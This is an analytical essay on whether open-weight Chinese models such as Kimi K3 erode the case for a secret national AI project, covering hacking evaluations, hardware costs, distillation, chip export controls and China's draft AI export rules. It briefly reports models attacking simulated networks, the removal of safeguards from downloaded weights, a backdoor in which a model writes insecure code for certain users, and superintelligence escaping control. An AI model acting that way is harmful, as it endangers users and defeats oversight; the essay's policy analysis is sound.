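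On AISI's simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Downloading a model and running it

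Moonshot stored K3's weights as 4-bit numbers, so each parameter takes up half a byte:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second can download the model's weights in about 31 hours, and an ordinary external hard disk can hold them. Running the model is harder, because the computer has to read the weights again for every token it produces.

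K3 reduces this work by using only some of its weights at a time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. SemiAnalysis lists 896 experts, from which the model selects 16 for each token, along with two that it always uses. As a result, only about 104 billion parameters, or 52 gigabytes, are in use at any moment. But the selection changes from token to token, so all 1.4 terabytes must be quickly accessible.

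An owner could run the model with its weights on a disk, but it would be very slow. A fast drive in a home computer reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so reading the 52 gigabytes needed for each token takes more than seven seconds, and an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about two hours. For normal use, the weights have to fit into the memory of the AI chips, with room left for the text the model is working on. K2 took up about 1 terabyte, and Notebookcheck gave its minimum hardware as 16 Nvidia H20 or H200 chips. Sixteen of the smaller H20s hold about 1.5 terabytes, or 1.5 times the size of the model. The last column of the table assumes that K3 needs the same ratio of memory to model size.

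| Hardware | Memory per chip | Chips to hold K3's weights | Chips with working space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 5 | 8 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 10 | 15 |
| Home graphics card | 12 GB | 117 | 175 |

Advanced AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A university, a medium-sized company or a rich criminal organisation could run K3 on its own machines, and a government could run many copies, but most individuals could not, even though they are free to download it. The home graphics card in the table can run small distilled versions of DeepSeek's models. Holding K3 would take at least 117 of these cards, which would need specialised equipment to connect them and would still be very slow.

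People without the hardware can pay a hosting company. In Artificial Analysis's tests, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. AISI estimates that one full attempt at its network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hosting company may notice misuse, whereas nobody can when the model runs on private machines. The company will notice much less if customers rent bare servers and install the model themselves.

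Smaller models later bring similar abilities to home computers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. In November 2026 one of the best models of that size, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B, scored 20 on the index, compared with 47 for K3.1 Pro. If the 2025 pattern still holds, people will be able to run a model about as capable as K3 at home in 2027.

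### The dispute over distillation

Five days before K3's weights were released, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. In June, the security company Graphistry had suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. Whether such distillation is illegal is disputed. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, and @IT reports that the American companies therefore complain that their terms of service were broken instead. According to the Manhattan Institute, fear of distillation is also one reason the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed.

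Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's progress to the additional post-training. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* also calls skill the simplest explanation and notes that Z.ai has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry. The first model dates from March 2021.

Skill and copying could both have contributed. A stronger model's answers are most useful in post-training, so Z.ai's statement about GLM-5.3 is true whether or not the company used such answers. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier than its pre-training, the initial training on very large amounts of data. One would expect this pattern from a company that copied American models' answers, but also from a skilled company short of chips, since pre-training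 usually needs more chips than post-training.

The dates limit how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable. Raschka's day counts imply that Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch, and foreign users lost access to it for part of that time. Five weeks is far too short to plan and train a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, copying Fable could have affected only the last stages of K3's training. Moonshot may have distilled older American models earlier, but the White House's accusation was about Fable.

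K3's weakness at hacking may be another clue. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. The American models that did so well in the government tests had some of their safeguards switched off, while the versions on sale refuse many requests for attack code. If K3 was trained on the public versions' answers, it couldn't have learned from the answers they refused to give.

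Future releases may give better evidence of how much distillation contributes to the catch-up. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Companies have also begun to obscure their models' chains of thought, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, which is valuable for training a copy. If distillation accounts for much of the catch-up, these measures should lengthen the lag. The lag had not grown when K3.1 Pro caught up in 64 days in November, but Moonshot had probably done most of the training before the new defences existed. The tighter chip rules arrived at about the same time as the defences, so a longer lag in 2027 would have two plausible causes.

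On present evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese developers some months of post-training. It can't by itself explain how they trained such large base models, and it required engineers who could have made much of the same progress without distillation, but more slowly.

### Why the real gap may be larger or smaller

Epoch AI and Raschka can only compare models that outsiders can test. Closed laboratories sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the public one. A secret national project would release nothing, so no public benchmark could measure how far ahead it was.

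Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. PortBench, a benchmark that CAISI keeps private, measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. The two were much closer on public tests, scoring 91.4 and 95.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions and 98.6 and 100 on a mathematics test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

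Tuning may explain the difference, but the mathematics test may also now be too easy to distinguish well between strong models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch AI's four-month figure accordingly would give a lag of nearly eight months. Mowshowitz adds that K3's published scores come from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses far more tokens than Fable or Sol would on similar tasks.

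Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through an outside hosting company, and the LessWrong analysis warns that a poor host can lower the scores. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

The published gap in hacking ability may also overstate the advantage that closed models give someone planning a crime. UK AISI and CAISI switched off safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but a criminal who buys access gets the version with the safeguards on. Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. An attacker will therefore compare what the open model can do with what the closed model's safeguards allow, and for some tasks the open model may already be more useful.

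The lag also differs between abilities. K3's overall cyber rating comes from one benchmark about a single piece of software. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on the simulated network. When Epoch AI tested models on photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, the open models trailed by about seven months. An average lag of four months could therefore hide a much longer or shorter lag in the few abilities that a government most wants to keep to itself.

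## Whether the spread of open models defeats a national project

A national project might aim to be first, to deny AI to rival states, or to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. If open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier, the project is still ahead, but criminals can get dangerous abilities from those models however well the project guards its own secrets.

### Being first

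If open models trail the project by four months, they do not give anyone else its newest AI. Premise 4, that the project cannot control who has the technology, is therefore false for that AI until others catch up. Four months may still be too short for the project to benefit from its lead. It could finish a defence against hacking that takes six weeks to build, but not one that takes a year.

The lead could also grow if AI took over part of the research. Suppose the project starts four months ahead of its closest rival and both have been working at the same pace. The project then builds AI that doubles its pace for a year, so it makes 24 months of progress, measured at the old pace, while a rival that does not speed up makes 12. By the end of the year, the project's lead has grown from 4 months of progress to 16.

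If the rival speeds up too, the project's lead depends on when it does so. If the rival reaches every stage four months after the project, including the stage at which AI doubles the pace of research, the lead stays at four months, although each month now contains twice as much progress as before. If the rival gets the research AI on the same day as the project, perhaps because a thief copied the weights at once, the lead falls to two months, since the rival covers the original gap at double speed.

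| When the rival's pace doubles | Project's position after a year | Rival's position after a year | Progress the rival still has to make | Time the rival needs to make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28 | 12 | 16 | 16 months |
| Four months after the project's | 28 | 20 | 8 | 4 months |
| On the same day | 28 | 24 | 4 | 2 months |

The table counts progress in months at the old pace, starting from the rival's original position.

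The public record so far looks most like the middle row. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at about three months for 2023 to 2025 and four months for early 2026. If AI had doubled the pace of the leading American laboratories but not of their rivals, the lag would have grown by a month every month. However, the record covers only released models, so it would not show whether a laboratory had begun to pull ahead in private.

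The distribution of chips suggests that a project could pull away once AI did most of the research, because copies of an AI researcher and the experiments they design all run on chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of its study by ServerNews. A Chinese laboratory with the same research AI could run fewer copies and test fewer ideas, so its research would speed up less. The outcome would then fall between the top two rows of the table.

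Advocates of a project can therefore reply that a short lead may be enough, because the project would use it to gain a longer one. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one or two months would leave no margin, so this reply works only if the lead starts growing soon after the project begins, while the United States still has far more chips than China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* concedes that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, does not come until the 2030s.

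Another reply is that the leading laboratories can stop publishing. They already keep their weights and many of their methods secret, and rivals have still kept up, but a national project could also stop selling access to its models, which would end distillation. The Institute for Progress puts the present American lead at about 6.5 months. It reasons that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, but that Chinese laboratories make up roughly half of that through distillation (summarised in Heffernan 2026, *United States vs China*). If this is right, withholding access could by itself double the lead.

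That probably overstates the benefit of secrecy. Skilled engineers, published methods and flattering benchmarks would also make a lead shorter than one would expect from chips alone, and Moonshot had only five weeks to copy Fable before it launched Kimi K3. Still, a silent project could read everything that Moonshot and DeepSeek publish and give nothing back, an advantage that the critics tend to overlook. Followers who publish openly help one another catch up, but they can't learn from each other what only the leader knows.

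### Denying AI to rival states

China trains its own models and, at the present lag, gets most new abilities within a year, so secrecy can't permanently keep those abilities from China. The United States may be able to limit how many copies of a model China can run, and how fast China trains the next one, by restricting China's supply of chips.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million from Nvidia. Its flagship chip performs about a seventh as much computation as Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply number by performance and find that Huawei will produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to stay around four years behind until 2030. Export controls keep the machines that print the densest chips out of China, and Chinese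 versions probably won't be ready before the 2030s. Huawei plans to compensate by linking 8,192 chips into one system, but distant chips exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones.

China still relies on foreign hardware. The Institute for Progress forecasts, according to ServerNews, that the computing power available to China will grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips supplying about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. Huawei's entire output for 2026 adds at most about 0.75 million H100-equivalents, since its flagship chip counts as half an H100. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and the Institute expects this supply to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

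The United States both loosened and tightened its controls on these chips in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, relaxed its licensing policy for exporting some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The rule's conditions cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States.

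On 16 November BIS announced a much stricter rule on renting computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know the centre will give a company with its headquarters or parent in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies from other countries under US arms embargoes. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. Centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. Supplying the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, unless the buyer is American and the supplier files monthly reports.

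The limit equals the computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, 750 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a hundred days, which is far too little to train a frontier model. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so about 27 chips can run one copy of Kimi K3, including its working memory, and 750 can run 27 copies. Unlinked data centres appear to count separately. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips below the limit in several places and use them to serve customers, though they would be useless for a single training run.

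If the rule stopped all growth in remote access, China would have about 7 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 8.8 million, by the Institute's figures. The effect will depend on enforcement. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions earlier reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reports that Beijing has threatened countermeasures.

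A rough calculation can convert a chip shortage into months of delay. Closing a 16-fold gap in computing power takes four doublings. If better methods keep halving the required computing power every eight months, a laboratory whose training runs never grow would need 32 months to reach the leader's present level. If its training runs also doubled in size every five or six months, it would need about 13 months, which matches the Institute's estimate. Chip controls that held could therefore lengthen the lag considerably, with or without a secret project.

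A leading state with many times as many chips as its rivals can also run many times as many copies of the same model to do research or search its own software for flaws. That advantage matters less for tasks that need few chips. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI across China's factories. The factories then generate industrial data, which can improve the next systems. Even successful controls on training chips might not prevent China from gaining an advantage this way.

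So premise 2, that the lead depends on secrecy, is at best partly true of competition between states. The US government seems to have reached a similar conclusion. The November rule also abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export control on model weights. The Biden administration had issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but nobody had enforced it.

### Keeping dangerous AI from criminals

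A secret US project cannot keep dangerous AI out of other people's hands if someone abroad releases a dangerous open-weight model, however long the project's lead is. Its guards and isolated servers protect only its own AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the problem to a published "cookbook" for biological weapons, which people could use indefinitely because nobody can recall it. The cost of hardware still delays some users, but the project's secrecy does not affect that delay.

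Whether withholding a model is pointless depends on who else has one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long various groups need to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. If the average wait is 1/λ years and the chance of finding one stays constant over time, the probability of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

In Commey's baseline, withholding a model delays ordinary defenders more than capable adversaries such as state agencies, because defenders have fewer ways to get round a restriction. Adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43 years, so after a year an adversary has a 61 per cent chance of having found one and a defender about 50 per cent. But an opportunistic criminal has almost no way to find a substitute, so publication gives him nearly the full benefit of the model. The rates are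 assumptions chosen to illustrate the argument, and Commey finds that any of four release policies can be best, depending on the inputs.

The model also assumes that groups find substitutes independently, but a foreign open release gives all of them a substitute at once. Opportunistic criminals, whom withholding had delayed most, get one on the same day as everyone else. Premises 3 and 4 are therefore strongest for this aim. A project can help by finding a threat early and preparing for it, but to stop the release it would need the other country's cooperation or some way to pressure that country.

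### How long atomic secrets lasted

The Manhattan Project is a useful test of these arguments because its secrets leaked within a few years, and yet nuclear weapons spread slowly.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recounts that atomic secrecy began with scientists. Before the Manhattan Project existed, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld results from publication because they feared that Nazi Germany would use them. The government later paid for the huge plants the work required and demanded secrecy in return. Germany was in fact nowhere near building a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several of the project's scientists came to blame mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress for risks they had taken, including a small risk of igniting the atmosphere during the first test.

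On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published a general account of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described how the project had separated uranium and produced plutonium, but left out the design of the bombs. Soviet planners learned from it which methods had worked. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable secret, that an atomic bomb was possible.

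Spies supplied much of what the Smyth Report omitted. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. On 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test, the Soviet Union tested a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. It still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and this work took most of the remaining time.

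The United States had a nuclear monopoly for those four years but did not turn it into lasting control of the technology. It had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947, and its proposal for international control, the Baruch Plan, failed. Its lead was far longer than any AI developer has now, but still too short to secure that control. Supporters of an AI project would answer that superintelligence could act much faster than a bomber fleet. That is possible, but their argument then depends on an ability that nobody has yet observed.

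By the 1960s outsiders could work out even the design of a bomb. An American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and in about three years they produced a design that experts thought would work. Today nine states have nuclear weapons. Many more could design one, but they would also need several kilograms of fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), and making either takes large, specialised plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects such plants and tracks the material. These controls have worked for decades after the main secrets got out.

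Like fissile material, AI chips are physical objects that are very hard to make, and only a few companies can produce the best ones. A state without them can make only limited use of a stolen method, just as the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb from Fuchs's description without fissile material. The history therefore supports controls on chips more than secrecy about research.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make it harder to contain. A copy of a model's weights is the finished product, and whoever has it needs only enough hardware to run it, whereas someone with a bomb's blueprint still has to build the bomb. Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability, while the amount of plutonium needed for a basic bomb has fallen much less. Chips also have millions of legitimate users. Moonshot gives its models away for anyone to copy, which no government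 did with a working bomb.

Secret AI work is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AGI development, by contrast, takes place inside commercial data centres that are extremely difficult to monitor. It warns that governments would act on rumours, since the belief that an adversary is months from AGI could cause a crisis.

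Open releases reduce this danger a little. Because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, CAISI could measure how good the model was, and American officials did not have to guess. Barnett and Scher write that a national project would need, among other things, a clear view of other countries' models and chip production. If China responded to an American project with a secret one, the United States would lose one of its best sources of information about how far ahead it was.

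### What secrecy costs

Critics also object that secrecy would weaken the project itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) warns that strict security could deter the best researchers. Ending distillation might add 6.5 months to the lead, based on the Institute for Progress's figures. Security rules that halved the speed of research would delay the project by more than that within two years, while a 10% slowdown would delay it by less.

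A secret project also loses outsiders' help in finding its mistakes. Researchers worldwide can examine an open-weight model, and many can at least test a commercial one. In a secret project, this work falls to a few people with security clearances, who may depend on the project for their careers. Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and that they learned very little.

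The third drawback is that secrecy could drive allies away. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from nearly all American nuclear information. This helped push Britain to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. An American AI project that excluded friendly countries could likewise push them to build their own models, or to use Chinese ones that they can download for free.

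*The Manhattan Trap* suggests that very good secrecy has a further drawback, because a rival who can't keep pace by stealing might turn to military action instead.

### Responses other than a ban

Even if national control fails, governments could build advanced AI together, share its ownership, or prepare for its spread. So a ban covering all countries is not the only approach that could work, contrary to the conclusion in Premise 5.

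A joint international project, such as the CERN-style one that Marcus proposes, is the option closest to a ban. If it published its work, it would let others use it and give up any lead. If it kept its work secret, it would have to trust staff from many countries, some of them rivals, and Bostrom doubts that it could prevent espionage. He also argues that such a project would not stop companies and states from running competing ones. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, whose members voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The Soviet Union and its allies responded by setting up their own system, Intersputnik. To be the world's only developer of frontier AI, a joint project would need its members to ban all other development.

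Bostrom prefers a model he calls open global investment, in which one or more companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people, funds and states from all over the world could buy their shares. In the single-company version, an example he doesn't endorse over the others, a US corporation would sell stock to foreigners, including citizens and governments of rival powers. The US government could subsidise the company, restrict its competitors' access to chips and vet its staff, but would promise not to nationalise it. To make this promise credible, the company could keep some data centres abroad, or install switches that would shut its data centres down unless enough participating countries kept sending approval.

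Bostrom thinks states and wealthy individuals who own part of the company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. He also thinks this arrangement is fairer than a national project, which would leave out the 95.8 per cent of people who don't live in the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same share, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. Even if all Americans had equal stakes in a national project, the worldwide figure would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership today, which is still extremely unequal but slightly less so.

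A company can be widely owned while a few people hold most of the votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If founders' shares made up 1 per cent of the stock and ordinary shares the rest, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. He says votes should ideally be widely distributed too. He admits that shares are not enough at present to make America's rivals abandon their own efforts, and that the US government might still restrict what the company sells abroad.

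Bostrom's proposal for open global investment relies on slow diffusion or on governments suppressing competitors. A free model four months behind the company's best product would limit what the company could charge, reducing the profits meant to win over foreign investors. The proposal could still work if customers highly valued a lead of a few months. It would not keep dangerous abilities from criminals, because the company's shareholders cannot control what outsiders publish.

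Stout favours defence and adaptation, which starts from the opposite assumption, that the technology will spread, and holds that governments should use whatever time they have to prepare. A leading developer could give a new model to hospitals, banks and software companies some months before comparable models become public, which Commey calls a defender-first window. These organisations gain a head start only if they install their defences before public release and before an adversary finds a substitute.

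Defenders' chance of success depends heavily on how quickly they work. With a four-month window, about the recent open-weight lag, and Commey's baseline for adversaries, defenders who need three months on average to install a defence succeed about 65 per cent of the time. Those who need a year succeed about 25 per cent of the time. Both figures again assume a constant chance over time. Companies can often fix a software flaw within weeks, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to a population takes far longer. Adaptation is therefore more promising against hacking than against engineered diseases.

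These alternatives weaken premise 5 for anyone who mainly fears misuse or domination by one country, but not much for someone who, like MIRI, expects superintelligence to escape its builders' control. Foreign shareholders would not make such a system controllable, an international staff would face the same technical problem as a national one, and no one knows how to adapt to a system that can outwit every defender.

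## Whether governments can stop open releases

Weights become public only when somebody decides to upload them, and very few companies can make that decision for a model as capable as Kimi K3. Epoch AI has counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters since mid-2024, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on China and technology. They come from Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu. The Chinese government can give orders to all three companies, although opponents of a national project treat open releases as a fact that no government can change.

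### Why some companies publish their weights

ChinaTalk calls openness the "secret sauce" of Chinese AI companies, which have mostly been fast followers. By publishing weights, they gave up revenue but gained trust, name recognition and users worldwide. A German hospital that doesn't want to send patient records to a server in Beijing can instead run a downloaded model on its own machines. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that businesses get more control over their running costs.

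Chinese companies also have a reason to publish their models because they have too few chips to serve every customer themselves. When a foreign hosting company runs K3, it supplies the chips, and Moonshot gains users without serving them. Several hosts can offer the same model, so they compete on price. But the host may keep most of the money, which probably helps to explain why K3's licence is stricter than K2's and why companies now wait longer before they publish.

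The Chinese state has its own reasons to approve of open releases. Two days after Moonshot published K3's weights, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) presented open-weight models as a way to give poorer countries and small developers affordable advanced AI.

The leading American companies have more to lose from open releases. Customers pay them a premium for the best model, and would stop if any host could offer the same model for little more than it costs to run. Competitors could also study the model's design and generate as many answers as they liked to train their own models. A developer that discovers after release that a model is more dangerous than it seemed can do nothing about the copies already downloaded.

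All of these reasons would apply to a Chinese company that took the lead. Openness suits a company that is behind and needs users, so some Chinese laboratories may publish less as they catch up, whatever their government wants. Nvidia is in a different position because it sells chips to whoever runs the models. Shivam points out that wider use of open models increases demand for Nvidia's products. In March 2026, Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral AI, Perplexity, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab to build open frontier models.

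### Open and controllable

In a speech in July 2026 Xi Jinping backed open source and called for "controllability". His government pursues both aims abroad through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization in Shanghai a year earlier as a forum for sharing AI and coordinating rules, especially with developing countries. China's commerce ministry has since promised the organization's members easier terms for exports of technology that they need to build up their own abilities, share technology or write common rules. Membership could therefore become one way to get Chinese technology that other countries must wait for.

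On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions to the list mostly covered ways of processing rare earths, magnets and battery materials, where the rest of the world depends on China. The commerce ministry told journalists that the AI entries were meant to keep AI safe and controllable and to encourage openness and sharing, which match the two halves of Xi's position. It mentioned the risk that "non-state actors" could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, the risk that a secret American project can do least about.

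### Which models the draft covers

A guide for exporters by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) counts six AI technologies that nobody could export and 17 that would need a licence. Under two of these entries, a company could not export a model trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and would need a licence for one trained on "important data". China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The restrictions would apply even if the company exported only the weights and kept the data in China.

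There are two exceptions for important data. One covers data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data, the developer takes security measures, the model does not reproduce the important data in its answers, and those data have not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned. If officials count in tokens, a developer with 30 trillion tokens of training data could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data.

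Another entry covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training a model or running it faster. A licence is necessary if the model meets any of three tests.

1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten when the export takes place.

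No Chinese model released by 20 October met the first test, according to ChinaTalk. Epoch AI puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. If Chinese runs doubled in size every five or six months, they would cross it in about a year.

The second test matters more for now because of how Chinese companies design their models. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token, so Moonshot would have had to train it on some 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would reach it after 6 trillion. A count of total parameters therefore catches large mixture-of-experts models that a FLOP threshold misses. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai each have a model near or above 1 trillion parameters,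 but none above 2 trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion. ChinaTalk warns that a developer could also design a model to stay just under the limit.

The ranking test is the vaguest. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised ability, its safety, how efficiently its developer trained it, or how much people around the world use it. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms without naming any, and their rankings often disagree. K3 came fourth in the world on one combined score and tenth on another. It would have qualified both times, but whether a slightly weaker model was restricted might depend on which ranking an official consulted. A laboratory that published its weights on launch day would have to guess the model's ranking in advance.

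Reports differ on how these tests combine with the data rules. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on important data. On that reading, a company could freely export a model of any size that was not trained on such data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal trethe data rule and the three tests as separate entries, as does Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by an international law firm. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, gives the more detailed and more convincing account. It says that a model exempt from the data rule under the 0.1 per cent exception may still need a licence under the core-technology entry, which would make no sense if the tests applied only to models trained on important data. On this account,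 size alone would bring a new model like K3 under the export controls.

The three tests measure how big or successful a model is, neither of which shows whether it would help a criminal. Other entries address this more directly. The draft would prohibit exports of AI that writes malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the AI passed set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would also require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws, above certain benchmark scores. A general model such as GLM-5.3 may be good at finding flaws without having been built for it, and it is unclear from the published summaries whether these entries would cover such a model.

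### What a company could still do

China requires a licence to move restricted technology out of the country, so the same model could face different rules depending on how foreigners access it.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or personal computers | Outside the controls |
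| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run privately | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Export, with an automatic licence |

Customers in the first row never receive the weights. The commerce ministry has not defined the "lightweight" versions in the second row, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to assume that the label alone exempts a product.

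Under the rules in the last two rows, a company that wants to give its weights to one foreign bank would have to apply for an ordinary licence, while a company that gives them to the whole world could expect approval almost as soon as it filed. After publication the bank could download the model anyway, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. This makes more sense if Beijing wants to protect Chinese companies' property from private deals and takeovers while still letting them win users through open release than if it wants to keep capable models away from foreigners.

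The automatic licence applies only to restricted technologies, so a developer could not use it to publish a model trained on core data, for example. Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice. According to Shivam, who cites the interview, Colville also thinks the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud companies.

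One part of Announcement 48 took effect at once, on 16 October. Companies must now register exports of any of the 40 technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand, and must also register exports that were already under way on that date. Registration is not a licence, and companies judge for themselves whether they need to register. The requirement covers sales of technology, licences for its use abroad, and changes that put its Chinese owner under foreign control. ChinaTalk links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. Under the new rules, a similar company would need an export licence, so it could not escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters.

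It is less clear whether a company has to register before it publishes weights. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Registration has not stopped open releases, since Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the announcement. ChinaTalk had said companies might hurry to release large models before the final rule, because anything already public would be exempt. Moonshot may have hurried for this reason, or it may have kept to its schedule.

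The ministries accepted comments until 15 November and could issue the final list before the end of the year. Akin's summary, which appeared on 20 November, treats the list as a draft, but it also describes the comments as still due, so Akin may have written it before the deadline.

Whatever the final wording, even with automatic licences officials would know which company had a model, and they would have a procedure they could tighten if they decided the model was too dangerous or too valuable to give away. The United States has moved in the other direction. Its export control on weights also used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted published weights, and the Commerce Department has now abolished that control.

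### The American debate

The US government can't decide what Moonshot publishes, but it can make Chinese models harder to use in the United States. It could bar them from government contracts, forbid American cloud companies to host them, or sanction their developers. Restricting hosting is the most promising option because few users own enough chips to run a model the size of K3 themselves.

One good argument for restrictions is that a developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code for certain users, and no known test reliably rules this out, even with access to the weights. If the White House is right about distillation, American hosting of K3 also helps Moonshot profit from copied work. Companies that build products on Chinese models also depend on future releases that Beijing could now delay.

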